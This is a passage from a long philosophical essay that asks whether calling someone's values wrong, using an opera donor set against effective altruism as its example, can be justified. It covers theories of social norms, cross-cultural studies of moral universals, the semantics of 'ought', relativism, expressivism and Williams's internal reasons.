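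Valentini would say that the segregationists' norm created no obligation for Parks. Woods leaves her with an obligation of a sort, though "liable" only describes how a group operates its rules. This makes the view less objectionable than many readers will feel it is, but it also means that a critic gains less by showing that the opera donor is liable.

All three accounts try to explain why norms bind by appealing to something further. Dale Dorsey doubts that this is always necessary. In *Doing What's Done*, on the Blog of the APA, he imagines cheering after a solo by the jazz saxophonist Sonny Rollins, who is grateful. The next night he cheers partway through a Chopin étude played by the pianist Glenn Gould, and the staff show him out. His attitude to both performers is the same, so he doubts that he respected one but not the other. On his view, he simply had a reason to do what people do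 at classical concerts. This is close to the simple view, but the reasons it concerns may be quite weak, and it leads to the reformer problem only if they outweigh moral reasons.

### Whether norms reach what people care about

These accounts mainly concern conduct. The donor can respect her neighbours' commitment to queueing by standing in the queue, even if she thinks queueing is silly. Valentini describes Luigi, a devout Catholic who is bored by church but goes every Sunday because he believes he ought to. Testini argues that Luigi must at least *want* a world in which people go to church, or his commitment wouldn't make sense. If that is right, upholding a norm requires certain desires, though merely complying with one does not.

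Some norms do cover attitudes, such as the expectation that parents love their children and that mourners grieve. Suppose the donor's town had a norm that everyone should care more about distant children than about opera. On Valentini's account, the donor would have to give up something she loves out of respect for her neighbours' commitments. That seems too much to require, especially as Valentini thinks the commitments most central to a person's sense of self deserve the most respect. Owens's loving father acts from affection, and the obligation is valuable alongside it, so the norm doesn't show that he cares about the wrong things.

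Woods's account extends more easily to values. The town could treat indifference to distant children as liable to blame, and the donor couldn't escape that liability by pretending to care, since Woods thinks a person can be rude even if everyone thinks she is polite. She might then have a reason to become someone who cares about the children. But if someone offered her a million dollars to stop loving opera, she would also have a reason to try, and the offer wouldn't show that opera isn't worth loving. The critic claims that the children matter more, and the town's readiness to blame her is not evidence for that unless the agreement of so many people is a sign that they are right.

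### What societies in fact share

The critic might think that some norms are so widely shared that they escape these problems. On this view, these norms are what morality is everywhere, so no reformer in any society could be right to reject them. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) looked for such norms. It describes morality as a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, and predicted that seven kinds of cooperative behaviour would count as morally good in every culture: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly, and respecting property.

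To test this, they searched ethnographers' accounts of 60 societies, a sample that researchers had drawn to represent human societies across six regions. They collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms from 603 sources published over three centuries. Two of them coded each paragraph for whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs they had found relevant, and the three settled their disagreements by discussion. This produced 962 observations, and in 961 of them the behaviour was considered good. The exception was among the Chuuk of the Pacific, who could admire open theft because it showed that the thief was not intimidated.

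In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) used a computer program to extend the search to 256 societies. They listed words associated with each value, such as "clan" for family and "iou" for reciprocity, and the program counted how often these words appeared in 9,653 paragraphs on ethics. The table gives the share of societies in which each method detected each value.

| Value | Curry and colleagues, 60 societies by hand | Alfano and colleagues, the same 60 by machine | Alfano and colleagues, all 256 by machine |
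|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 78% | 88% | 80% |
| Group | 73% | 95% | 90% |
| Reciprocity | 72% | 88% | 74% |
| Bravery (by machine, also generosity) | 53% | 92% | 81% |
| Deference | 58% | 92% | 84% |
| Fairness | 15% | 58% | 47% |
| Property | 90% | 85% | 78% |

The machine figures are less reliable. In the sample that people had already coded, the program found 110 of the 138 paragraphs about family values, but it also flagged 469 that were not about them. A word count also cannot distinguish "helping your family is good" from "helping your family is bad". Spot checks found some apparent counterexamples, including an ethnographer's report that the !Kung San of southern Africa attach no value to fighting and have no ideal of bravery.

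The hand coding has weaknesses too. The coders' initial agreement was only moderate overall and poor on fairness, though they never disagreed about whether a paragraph was positive or negative. They could code a paragraph as positive for the bare phrase "family loyalty", which made a positive result easier to get. But the ethnographers weren't looking for these values, so a value missing from the record may still have existed in the society. The finding that no society in the sample condemned any of the seven values seems fairly solid, and it counts against the idea that moral codes vary without limit.

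Wide agreement on values helps the critic much less than he might hope, because people who share values can still rank them differently. Curry and colleagues did not measure how societies rank the seven values, but their impression was that the order of family and group varied from place to place. In a comment published with the study, the philosopher David Wong gives an example from within a single tradition. Confucius taught that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, whereas the later Confucian Xunzi taught that a son should follow righteousness rather than his father. Both could agree that family loyalty and justice are good. Wong doubts that every serious conflict of this kind has a uniquely correct resolution.

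Societies can also share a value but apply it differently. Respect for property was the most widespread of the seven values in the hand-coded sample, but societies varied in who could own what, and some let people own other people. A slave owner could therefore appeal to an almost universal norm against a reformer who opposed slavery. The reformer would hardly appear in the data, because the archive describes whole societies and, as Alfano and colleagues note, does not allow comparisons between groups within them.

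### How shared norms and effective altruism condemn each other

In another comment on the 60-society study, the psychologist Paul Bloom mentions utilitarian friends who argue that kinship has no special moral weight, and asks whether people like them are a problem for the theory. They are a problem for anyone who appeals to both shared norms and effective altruism. When Curry and colleagues coded for family and group values, their examples of good behaviour included favouring one's relatives and members of one's group. Effective altruists, including Singer, often criticise such favouritism.

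The difference shows up in what effective altruists say they value. *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) compared 119 effective altruists with 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger and 176 members of the general population. One questionnaire was based on the same list of cooperative values. The effective altruists gave less weight than the other two groups to family loyalty, reciprocity and deference, and more strongly endorsed helping people impartially. They did not reject shared morality entirely, since the three groups did not differ in how much they valued care and avoiding harm. In all three samples, people who put more weight on loyalty to their group also tended to be more inclined towards impartial and effective giving.

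*Biased Benevolence* (Law, Campbell and Gaesser, 2019) reports that people generally approve of helping both those close to the helper and those who are socially distant, as long as one doesn't come at the expense of the other. In its main experiments, the helper could do more good for someone distant, but only by using resources that would otherwise have gone to someone closer. Across the four studies in the published version, participants judged it less morally acceptable to help the distant person at the closer one's expense. They also thought worse of the helper's relationships, and the choice harmed cooperation.

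Separate experiments by McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2020) suggest why. Participants judged people who helped a stranger instead of a relative, and people who did the opposite, and their judgments depended on whether they thought the helper had violated an obligation. When the helper's role required impartiality, the usual judgment reversed, and participants considered the person who helped the stranger more moral and more trustworthy. The shared norm therefore seems to be that people should meet the obligations of their position, which don't always put relatives first. Most people don't think a private donor's position requires impartiality, but an effective altruist would say that they should think so.

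The suspicion that impartial people neglect those close to them may also be unfair. Amormino, Kagel and colleagues note in *Close relationship partners of impartial altruists do not report diminished relationship quality* that most people view impartial altruists as poorer partners. But the altruists' actual partners, who were similarly altruistic themselves, reported relationships no worse than other people's. Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues found in *Impartial Beneficence Predicts Greater and More Uniform Concern for Others*, which covers three preregistered studies with 1,716 Americans, that people who endorse impartial helping show greater concern for others overall and spread it more evenly across relationships. If the suspicion is unfair, part of the public's disapproval rests on a factual mistake. But correcting it would not remove the conflict, because a devoted husband can still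 send money abroad that his brother could have used.

These experiments make the critic's appeal to shared norms risky, although none of them asked about opera, and people who favour a brother over a stranger might still favour a stranger's life over a better production of *Tosca*. If the donor paid her sister's school fees instead of giving to the opera, an effective altruist could say that she was neglecting children who needed the money far more. If she sent it to those children, many of her neighbours could say that she was neglecting her sister. If conflict with a standard were enough to make someone's values wrong, hers would be wrong whether or not she cared more about her sister.

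## What "wrong" means when it is said of another's values

A critic who calls the opera donor's values wrong presumably means more than that they conflict with some standard, since any set of values does that. The word "ought" can help clarify what he means, because linguists have studied it far more closely than "wrong", and someone who thinks the donor's values are wrong will usually also think that she ought to care about something else.

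### "Ought" and the ranking behind it

Most work on "ought" now starts from a theory that goes back to Kratzer's *What ‘must’ and ‘can’ must and can mean* (1977). She argued that words like "ought" and "must" are relative, so that "must" means "must, given something", and the conversation usually makes clear what. "She must be at the opera tonight" normally means that she must be there, given what the speaker knows of her habits. "She must declare her gift" means that she must, given the tax rules.

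This simple version fails when the rules are inconsistent. Suppose one bylaw in the donor's town requires gifts to the opera and another forbids them. Anything follows logically from a contradiction, so given the bylaws she must give to the opera, must not give to it, and must do anything else, such as paint her front door green. Kratzer's solution was to separate facts from ideals, an approach Stephen Finlay sets out and then argues against in *‘Ought’: Out of Order*. The facts determine which possibilities are open. The ideals, which may be goals, laws or moral principles, rank those possibilities by how closely each one satisfies the ideals. "She must do it" is true if she does it in all the highest-ranked possibilities, and "she may do it" is true if she does it in some of them. Linguists treat "ought" as slightly weaker than "must", but the difference doesn't matter for the donor.

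Suppose she has $5,000 and will spend all of it on malaria nets, give all of it to her town's opera, or keep it for herself. We can crudely represent the impartial good with two ideals: that somebody else benefits, and that a child survives who would otherwise have died. We can represent her own attachments with two more: that the money goes to something she enjoys, and that the opera receives it.

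| What she does | Somebody else benefits | A child survives | It goes on something she enjoys | Her town's opera receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys nets | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Gives to the opera | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Keeps the money | No | No | Yes | No |

One possibility ranks above another if it satisfies every ideal that the other satisfies and at least one more. Nets rank first by the impartial good, the opera second and keeping the money last. The opera ranks first by her attachments, keeping the money second and nets last. So the critic speaks truly when he says "She ought to buy nets" with the impartial good in mind. A friend who is thinking of her attachments also speaks truly when saying "She ought not to buy nets, she ought to support the opera". The two sentences sound contradictory, but both can be true because they rely on different rankings, just as "The opera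 house is on the left" and "The opera house is on the right" can both be true when the speakers are facing each other.

If the child's survival and the gift to the opera are on a single list of ideals, buying nets satisfies one and supporting the opera satisfies the other, so neither option ranks higher. It is then false that the donor ought to buy nets and false that she ought to support the opera. It is still true that she ought not to keep the money, because she gives it away in all the highest-ranked possibilities. To decide between nets and opera, someone has to supply a ranking that puts one of them first. The theory allows any ranking, including one based on Lyra's hat rule, so it explains what the critic's sentence means without giving the donor any reason to use his ranking. A moral realist can accept all of this and add that one of the rankings is correct.

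### "Ought" relative to an end

Finlay (2009), in *Oughts and Ends*, replaces the ranking with something simpler, an end that the action serves. "In order to evade arrest, Max ought to mingle with the crowd" and "In order to be arrested, Max ought not to mingle with the crowd" can both be true. Finlay explains this "ought" through the one used in predictions, such as "It ought to rain tomorrow", which he takes to be about probability. The first sentence about Max means, roughly, that mingling gives him a better chance of evading arrest than anything else he could do. It is false if slipping out of the back door would give him a better chance.

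One of Finlay's arguments for the change uses an example from earlier work in linguistics. Suppose you want to go to Harlem and would also like to kiss the footballer Ruud van Nistelrooy, who will be on the A train. If both goals go into the ranking, you kiss him in all the highest-ranked possibilities, so it comes out true that, to go to Harlem, you have to kiss him. Finlay instead adds your arrival in Harlem to the assumed facts and asks what happens in every possibility where you get there. You don't kiss van Nistelrooy in all of those. Kratzer's defenders have proposed repairs, including a second ranking that applies only after the first. The dispute makes little difference to the donor's critic, because on either theory the truth of an "ought" sentence depends on something that the conversation supplies.

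Moral criticism rarely mentions an end, but Finlay thinks it has one, which speakers leave out for rhetorical effect. People usually leave unsaid what they expect everyone in the conversation to take for granted. So a critic who says only "You ought to buy nets" treats saving lives as an end that the donor shares or had better share, and this puts pressure on her to agree. In *Confusion of Tongues*, Finlay (2014) tries to explain the special features of moral language systematically along these lines. On his theory, what the critic says is true if buying nets is the best way to save lives, and the pressure, which comes from how he says it, doesn't affect whether it is true.

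The theory doesn't show that the donor is right either. If Max morally ought to turn himself in, his wish to escape doesn't mean that he ought, without qualification, to mingle with the crowd. Similarly, the donor ought to give to the opera in order to keep it open, but her love of the opera doesn't mean that she ought, without qualification, to give to it.

### Judgments that presuppose shared motives

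On Finlay's theory, the critic can truly say that the donor ought to buy nets even if she has no interest in saving lives. Gilbert Harman argued in 1975 that an important class of moral judgments, which he called inner judgments, does not work like this. They include judgments that someone ought or ought not to have done something, and that it was right or wrong *of* them to do it. Calling someone evil, or calling what they did a disaster, is not an inner judgment.

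In Harman's view, an inner judgment implies that the agent had reasons to act differently and that the speaker endorses those reasons. He also thought, much as Bernard Williams did, that an agent's reasons come from the agent's own goals and intentions. Together these claims imply that inner judgments make sense only about people who share the relevant motives. Harman imagined a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, raised to respect "the family" and despise everyone else, who has been assigned to kill a bank manager. Harman thought we could call this man a monster and try to stop him, but that it would be a misuse of language to say he ought not to kill the manager, because he isn't motivated by the considerations that motivate us.

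Harman thought the shared motives came from a tacit agreement, in which people intend to keep certain rules on the understanding that others will too. He used this to explain why most people think harming someone is worse than failing to help them. Everybody gains from a rule against harm, but the rich and strong gain much less than others from a rule requiring mutual aid, so the parties settle for a strong rule against harm and a weak one about helping. If he was right, the opera donor is party to an agreement that forbids her to hurt the children but may require her to do little to save them. The critic could still make an inner judgment about her if she has some of the relevant motives, and she probably does if she would wade into the pond for a drowning child.

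The theory has an awkward consequence for worse people. Harman accepted that it sounds odd to say that it was wrong of Hitler to order genocide, and he thought this was because Hitler was so far from having any motives we could appeal to. A simpler explanation is that "wrong" is an absurd understatement. Harman replied that Stalin's crimes were also enormous, yet the same judgment about Stalin did not sound odd to him. Many readers will hear no difference between the two cases, and even if there is one, a judgment that sounds odd may still be true.

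Relativism comes in several forms. Harman, in *What Is Moral Relativism?*, separates the view that different people can be subject to different ultimate moral demands from the view that moral judgments refer implicitly to a speaker, a group or a set of standards. If only the first is true, the critic may be holding the donor to a demand that doesn't apply to her. If only the second is true, his judgment may be correct, but it includes an unspoken "by these standards".

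### Aliens who sort pebbles

Many people will feel that the unspoken qualification "by the standards of people like us" spoils the criticism. When they call cruelty wrong, they mean it without that qualification. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008) tells a story that helps to show how "wrong" could depend on human values without including the qualification.

The story is about a species that sorts pebbles into heaps. They can't say what makes a heap correct, but they agree that nothing matters more than making correct heaps. The reader eventually sees that a heap is correct if it has a prime number of pebbles, so seven is correct and eight is not. A heap of 1,957 might pass for correct until somebody divides it into 19 heaps of 103.

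Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, thinks that "right" names what human values pick out, such as life, happiness and fairness. It doesn't mean "whatever the speaker happens to value", just as "prime" doesn't mean "whatever number the speaker happens to like". In his view, if a pill made everyone enjoy cruelty, cruelty would still not be right; people would have stopped caring about what is right. The pebble-sorters aren't mistaken about right and wrong, because they have no opinions on the subject. They care about which heaps are prime, and they are mostly correct about that.

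On this view, a critic can say that an alien who tortures for fun acts wrongly, without adding "by our standards", and be right whatever the alien thinks. The critic can also allow that humans make mistakes about right and wrong, just as a pebble-sorter can misjudge a large heap.

But Yudkowsky's account gives no motive to anybody who doesn't care about what is right. In the comments under *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, one reader points out that a superintelligent machine would easily see that the pebble-sorters were talking about prime numbers, even if they didn't see it themselves. Another replies that the first reader can see it too, and asks whether they will now dedicate their life to sorting pebbles. They won't, because they know that a heap of eight is incorrect but have no interest in correct heaps. An alien could know in the same way that torture is wrong. Yudkowsky can say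 that the alien *should* care about what is right instead of about heaps, and on his account that is true. But "should", like "right", refers to what human values pick out, so the alien can agree without being moved.

The opera donor's case is less clear because she is human. Perhaps she shares the values that "right" names and has misjudged what follows from them, as a pebble-sorter might misjudge a heap of 1,957. Then she is mistaken, and enough reflection ought to show it. But suppose she would prefer the opera to the child's life however long she thought about it. If "right" names what most human beings value, she is like a pebble-sorter and makes no mistake by caring about something else. If the word names what *she* values when she uses it, then she and the critic don't contradict each other when he says that her gift is wrong and she says that it isn't. That is hard to believe, because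 they seem to be disagreeing.

### Moral Twin Earth

Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons turned that difficulty into an argument in the early 1990s. They started from Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers is not H2O. Its inhabitants also call the liquid "water". If an Earthling says "Water is H2O" and a visitor from Twin Earth says "Water is not H2O", they aren't disagreeing, because they are talking about different liquids.

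Horgan and Timmons were arguing against Richard Boyd, who held that moral words get their meaning in a similar way. On his theory, "good" refers to whatever property regulates the word's use, meaning whatever property tends to cause people to call things that have it "good". Daniel Muñoz gives a short version of the case against this. Suppose that pleasure regulates our use of "good" and that beauty regulates its use on Twin Earth. An Earthling says that only pleasure is good, and his twin denies it. If Boyd is right, the twins mean different things by "good" and have nothing to disagree about, but they seem to disagree. *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) observes that the two speakers in the "water" case don't seem to disagree, which suggests that moral words don't work like the names of substances.

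Freiman's *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* lists several naturalist theories of value that the argument also threatens, including those that define value by people's dispositions. Any account on which the critic and the donor mean different things by "ought" or "right" has the same problem, whether the difference comes from a ranking, an end or a set of values. The problem can arise between two people on the same planet, such as a critic guided by welfare and a donor guided by beauty.

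Some philosophers reply that our intuitions about the case are poor evidence. Muñoz reports Janice Dowell's objection that the intuition about what the twins' words mean has "no probative value". English speakers may be good judges of what English words mean, but nobody is a competent speaker of an imaginary language. Horgan and Timmons's *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth* answers a separate attempt by Jorn Sonderholm to debunk the intuitions. Dowell may be right about imaginary planets, but her objection doesn't help much with the critic and the donor, who both speak English and think they are arguing.

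Relativists can instead accept that the two disagree but deny that they must therefore mean the same thing. Geirsson (2014), in *Moral Twin Earth, Intuitions, and Kind Terms*, notes that Horgan and Timmons rely on the intuition that people from the two planets could have genuine moral disagreements. Reaching a conclusion about meaning from that intuition takes a further step. Suppose a husband says "I want to spend our savings on a car" and his wife says "I want to spend our savings on the roof". Both statements can be true, but the couple still disagree, because they can't do both. The critic and the donor may disagree in this way about her $5,000.

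People who disagree about whether someone's values are wrong may also be arguing about how to use the word "wrong". Two people can know everything about a chess champion and still argue over whether she is an athlete, perhaps because a newspaper is about to choose its athlete of the year. David Plunkett and Tim Sundell have suggested that many moral disputes work like this. People argue over what to call "good" because things called good tend to get money and praise.

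These replies explain why the critic and the donor clash, but not why he thinks she is *mistaken*. Calling her values wrong usually suggests that she is, although surveys of ordinary people find less agreement about this than philosophers tend to assume. Neither the husband nor his wife is mistaken in wanting what they want, so a relativist who stops here has explained the clash but made the critic's "wrong" a weaker criticism than it usually seems.

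### Taking a stand against someone's values

Expressivists start with the conflict between people's values, which C. L. Stevenson called disagreement in attitude and Allan Gibbard describes as disagreement about what to do. On their view, when the critic calls the donor's values wrong, he is expressing disapproval of caring more about an opera season than about a child's life, or a plan not to live like that himself.

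Expressing disapproval is different from reporting it. If "Stealing is wrong" meant "I disapprove of stealing", a brain scan could provide evidence that stealing is wrong. Beddor notes in *Fallibility for Expressivists* that a scan or a psychoanalyst could give someone reasons to think that they disapprove of stealing, but that reasons to think stealing is wrong are reasons to disapprove of it. Expressivists say that "Stealing is wrong" expresses disapproval of stealing in the same way that "Grass is green" expresses the belief that grass is green. Someone who says that grass is green is talking about grass, even though they are expressing a belief.

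This lets the critic disapprove of the donor's values whether or not she shares his motives, accepts his standard or means the same by "wrong". Simon Blackburn's quasi-realism tries to go further and show that expressivists are entitled to everything ordinary people say about morality, including the things that make it sound like a matter of fact. *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism* (Bex-Priestley 2018) explains how this works. Calling it true that stealing is wrong adds nothing to calling stealing wrong, so an expressivist who disapproves of stealing can say that it is true. To say that torture is wrong whatever anyone thinks of it is to disapprove of torture in all circumstances, including those in which people like it. The critic can therefore say that the donor's values would be wrong even if he came to share them, meaning that he is against becoming a person who holds them.

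Expressivists can even make sense of the thought that at least one party to a moral disagreement must be mistaken. In *Quasi-Realism for Realists*, Streumer (2025) suggests that someone who says this may be expressing disapproval of two people reacting in opposite ways to the same facts. He argues that relativists can give a similar interpretation. On the crudest relativism, "wrong" ascribes the property of being disapproved of by the speaker. Its defenders can say that "at least one of them is mistaken" also ascribes a property, which a thing has when the speaker disapproves of people reacting to it in opposite ways. If this kind of interpretation works for expressivists, Streumer sees no reason why it should fail for relativists, and he thinks the remaining difference between the two views is unimportant.

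Whether this interpretation works for either is controversial. Most people who say that the critic or the donor must be mistaken would be surprised to hear that they were objecting to a variety of attitudes. Expressivists can answer that people can use words properly without knowing what state of mind those words express. That seems fair, but it makes the interpretation hard to test.

The word "not" causes a more technical problem. Compare three descriptions of the critic:

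- He does not think that giving to the opera is wrong.
- He thinks that giving to the opera is not wrong.
- He thinks that not giving to the opera is wrong.

In terms of disapproval, the first sentence means that he does not disapprove of giving to the opera, and the last means that he disapproves of not giving to it. There is no third place to put the "not", so the middle sentence has no translation. Expressivists can add another attitude, which Streumer calls toleration, and say that it is incompatible with disapproval, but they then need to explain why. Two beliefs conflict when they can't both be true, but expressivists can't start with that explanation if they want to explain moral truth in terms of attitudes.

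### Egan's argument that the critic cannot be fundamentally wrong

If calling values wrong means taking a stand against them, the critic should still be able to wonder whether his own stand is wrong. Blackburn explains such doubts by people's admiration for information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence. The critic knows that other people's opinions suffer when they lack these qualities, and it would be "unpardonably smug" to think himself exempt. So when he says "I might be mistaken", he is worrying that his opinion would not survive if he improved in these ways.

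Egan (2007), in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, argues that this explanation fails for fundamental errors, which are beliefs that are both mistaken and stable. He calls a belief stable if its holder would keep it through every change they would welcome as an improvement. Ridge (2015), in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, points out that a person's idea of an improvement can itself change, so he suggests that a stable belief must survive every series of changes in which the believer endorses each change at the time.

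Gibbard provides an example of someone who might make such an error, an ideally coherent Caligula who aims only to make other people suffer as much as possible. He is a coherent eccentric, an imagined agent whose values are repugnant or bizarre but who makes no factual or logical mistake. Nothing that he would count as an improvement would change his mind. Applied to the donor's critic, Egan's argument goes roughly as follows:

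1. There is no kind of moral error that other people can make but that the critic can rule out in his own case merely by thinking about it. To believe otherwise would be smug.
2. Other people can be fundamentally mistaken. Caligula's belief that he ought to torture people is stable, and it is false.
3. On Blackburn's account, the critic's own moral belief is mistaken only if some improvement would lead him to abandon it.
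4. If the belief is stable, no improvement would lead him to abandon it.
5. So none of the critic's beliefs can be both stable and mistaken, and he can know this merely by thinking about it.

The conclusion conflicts with the first two claims. The critic can call Caligula stably mistaken because he judges Caligula by the improvements that he himself admires, and Caligula admires different ones. But the critic also judges himself by the improvements he admires. Egan therefore concludes that on this view "I can't be fundamentally wrong about morality, though others can".

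Blackburn replied in 2009 that Egan had confused two kinds of change. A belief is stable if it survives every change the believer would *regard* as an improvement. To be guaranteed true, it would have to survive every change that really *is* an improvement. The critic might be so misguided that he wouldn't recognise a real improvement, and then his belief could be both stable and false.

Ridge accepts the distinction but doesn't think it settles the matter. Quasi-realists promised to say what state of mind each ordinary moral remark expresses, and Blackburn has not said what "I might be stably mistaken" expresses. Sebastian Köhler made a similar complaint. For an expressivist, to judge that a change is an improvement is to approve of it, so someone can't easily approve of a change while believing that they would never regard it as an improvement. Blackburn also says that if a belief is false,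 replacing it with the truth would be an improvement. Beddor objects that this makes the account circular, because it explains moral error in terms of improvement and improvement in terms of avoiding moral error.

Ridge's own reply depends on the difference between "would" and "might". A person can believe that the sun will rise tomorrow and admit a tiny chance that it won't. Likewise, the critic can believe that his view of the donor *would* survive every improvement and admit that it *might* not. He contradicts himself only if he is completely certain that it would survive. Ridge thinks anyone that confident is already unpardonably smug, so expressivism can't be blamed for the smugness.

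This is a neat answer, but Bex-Priestley thinks it confuses being too certain that you will never change your mind with believing yourself immune to an error that others can make. The second fault remains even if the critic has no certainty at all, because he must still accept that *if* one of his moral judgments is stable, then it is true. An expressivist who follows Blackburn can't consistently deny this, whereas a realist can, because a realist thinks the moral facts might be out of reach of anything the critic would call an improvement.

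Bex-Priestley pictures moral improvement as a walk through a hall of imaginary observers, each better informed or more sensitive than the last. The critic admires one of them, who admires another, and so on up to an observer with nothing left to improve. The donor might start from different admirations and finish in another part of the hall. An expressivist could hope that everyone ends up in the same place, or she could say that people who finish elsewhere are not mistaken, which brings back a kind of relativism. Bex-Priestley does neither. He can't bring himself to think that Caligula is right about torture, so he accepts the asymmetry and gives up the first claim in Egan's argument.

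He thinks the critic loses very little by this. The critic can still doubt every one of his moral opinions, including the most basic, and still believe that the donor has better moral judgment. He only has to believe that his mistakes are ones he could in principle correct. Lenman (2014), in *Gibbardian Humility*, also plays down the danger by asking what is bad about smugness. A critic who listens to the donor and takes her objections seriously doesn't seem smug in any ordinary sense, whatever his theory implies about an imaginary Caligula.

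The problem seems worse when the donor is an expressivist too. By the same reasoning, she must conclude that if her preference for the opera is stable, it is correct. Each of them then has a guarantee that the other has no reason to accept. Ridge mentions this as a further reason to doubt that Egan's result is even coherent, and it is an odd position for two people who agree completely about what moral judgments are.

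Beddor tries to avoid this problem by giving up Blackburn's explanation of doubt. In his view, "I might be mistaken" expresses uncertainty, just as "It might be raining" does. The critic gives some probability to the claim that the donor's values are not wrong, and he can still do so while assuming that his own view would survive every improvement. He can therefore think he might be stably mistaken. An expressivist then has to explain what moral uncertainty is if moral judgments are attitudes. It can't be a degree of disapproval, because a person can be nearly sure that something is slightly wrong, or only half sure that it is very wrong.

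Beddor builds on the idea that judging something wrong involves an attitude towards blame. In a simplified version, the more wrong a person thinks an act is, the more severe the blame they approve of, and the surer they are, the more strongly they approve of it. So a critic who is nearly sure that the donor's values are slightly wrong strongly approves of blaming her mildly, while one who is half sure that they are very wrong moderately approves of blaming her severely.

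## The view that values answer only to the agent's own outlook

Expressivists explain what the critic is doing when he calls the donor's values wrong, but their explanation gives her no reason to change them. She can agree that he disapproves and still ask why that should matter to her. Philosophers in the tradition of David Hume think that only something in her own outlook could give her a reason, such as a desire she already has or a concern she would come to have if she thought more clearly. On this view, which many philosophers call subjectivism about reasons, her values can be mistaken only by standards that come from her own outlook.

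### Hume on unreasonable preferences

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argued that reason and passion can never really conflict. By a passion he meant roughly any desire or emotion. Beliefs represent the world, as copies represent an original, and a belief is false when it doesn't match the world. Passions, he thought, don't represent anything. His anger no more refers to another object than his thirst or his height does. A passion therefore can't misrepresent anything, so it can't be contrary to truth or reason.

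Passions do come with beliefs, though, and Hume allowed that people call a passion unreasonable when it depends on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or when the person acts on it by means that won't achieve the end. Even then, he thought, the judgment is unreasonable and not the passion. Someone who longs for a fruit because he thinks it delicious will stop longing for it once he learns that it isn't. Where there is no such error, Hume saw nothing unreasonable even in someone who would "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger", or who would choose his own total ruin to spare a complete stranger the least uneasiness. He thought reason favours neither self-interest nor morality.

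The opera donor passes this test because the opera house exists and her money helps keep it open. Hume could also explain why her critic feels that reason is on his side. Some passions are so calm that people mistake them for reason, and Hume counts benevolence and "kindness to children" among them. The critic may think he reasoned his way to the malaria charity when a strong, calm concern for children led him there.

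The doubtful step in Hume's argument is the claim that passions represent nothing. Anger at a colleague seems to represent what she did as an offence, so it seems mistaken if she did nothing offensive. Hume could reply that the mistake lies in a judgment that accompanies the anger. But then the critic can say that the donor's love of opera also comes with a false judgment, that the opera matters more than the children. To rule that out, Hume would have to show that there is no fact about what matters more, and his point about passions doesn't show that.

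### Williams's argument against external reasons

Bernard Williams took up the question in 1979, in *Internal and external reasons*. He begins with the simple idea that people have a reason to do whatever would serve one of their desires. Suppose a man wants a gin and tonic and believes the bottle in front of him contains gin, when it contains petrol. His desire and belief would explain why he mixed it with tonic and drank it, but it is odd to say he has a reason to drink it. So a desire gives someone no reason if it depends on a false belief, or if they are wrong about what would satisfy it. People can also have reasons they don't know about, as this man has a reason to leave the bottle alone.

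Williams also thinks people can deliberate from more than their desires. They can draw on loyalties, projects, patterns of emotional response and dispositions to evaluate things in certain ways, and none of these need be selfish. Besides finding means to their ends, they can work out how to fit two aims together, decide which of two conflicting aims they care about more, or settle what would make for an entertaining evening. By imagining an outcome in detail, people may lose an old desire or gain a new one. The donor could therefore have an internal reason to help the children even if she feels no inclination to do so now.

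His main example is Owen Wingrave, from a Henry James story that Benjamin Britten made into an opera (the donor may well have seen it). Owen's family insists that he must join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and no amount of deliberation from what he cares about would lead him to enlist. His family would not take back their claim on learning this. They think there is a reason for him to enlist whatever he cares about, which would make it an external reason. The argument of *Internal and external reasons* against them goes roughly as follows:

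1. If something is a reason for Owen to enlist, he could at some time enlist for that reason, and the reason would then help to explain what he did.
2. Nothing explains what a person intentionally does except something that motivates them. An external reason holds whatever Owen's motives are, so the bare fact that there is one could not explain his enlisting.
3. His *believing* that there is one could explain it. So Owen must be able to gain a new motive by coming to believe that his family's tradition gives him a reason.
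4. He must come to believe this by thinking about the matter correctly, and not because his family's rhetoric sweeps him along. So the external claim implies that if Owen deliberated rationally, he would come to want to enlist, whatever he wanted before.
5. But rational deliberation has to start from motives that Owen already has. If it could lead him from those to enlisting, his reason would be internal after all.
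6. So claims about external reasons are false.

Williams ends a little more cautiously, allowing that some of these claims may be incoherent or a misleading way of saying something else. He suspects that the speaker is often making a hopeful claim about an internal reason. When a patient denies any interest in his health and we tell him he has a reason to take his medicine, we may be assuming that at some level he must want to be well. The donor's critic may be assuming something similar about her and the children.

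Williams allows people to call someone inconsiderate, cruel or selfish, or to say that things would be a lot nicer if she cared about something else. In his view, they go wrong only if they add that she is being irrational or ignoring a reason she has, which he calls "bluff". He says the trouble with egoists "is not characteristically irrationality".

This view leaves room for moral criticism, but perhaps less than critics want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) considers a bank robber who would achieve nothing he cares about by stopping. On Williams's view, he has no reason to stop. There might still be a moral demand that he stop, based on other people's reasons for wanting no bank robberies. Most actual robbers want love, admiration or a place in society, so they probably have internal reasons to stop. But those reasons depend on the robber happening to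 have the right motives, and many philosophers have thought that nobody could escape morality by sincerely not caring about it.

### What Williams may have meant

Finlay (2009), in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, thinks that almost everyone has misread Williams's argument. On the usual reading, Williams claims that a reason must be able to motivate the person who has it, and that nothing can motivate a person without help from motives they already have. Finlay agrees with the critics that this argument is weak, whatever "able to motivate" means. If it means that an ideally rational Owen would want to enlist, his family can reply that an ideally rational Owen would care about military honour. If it means that Owen would want to enlist after thinking clearly from his present concerns, they can ask why they should accept a condition that already rules out their claim.

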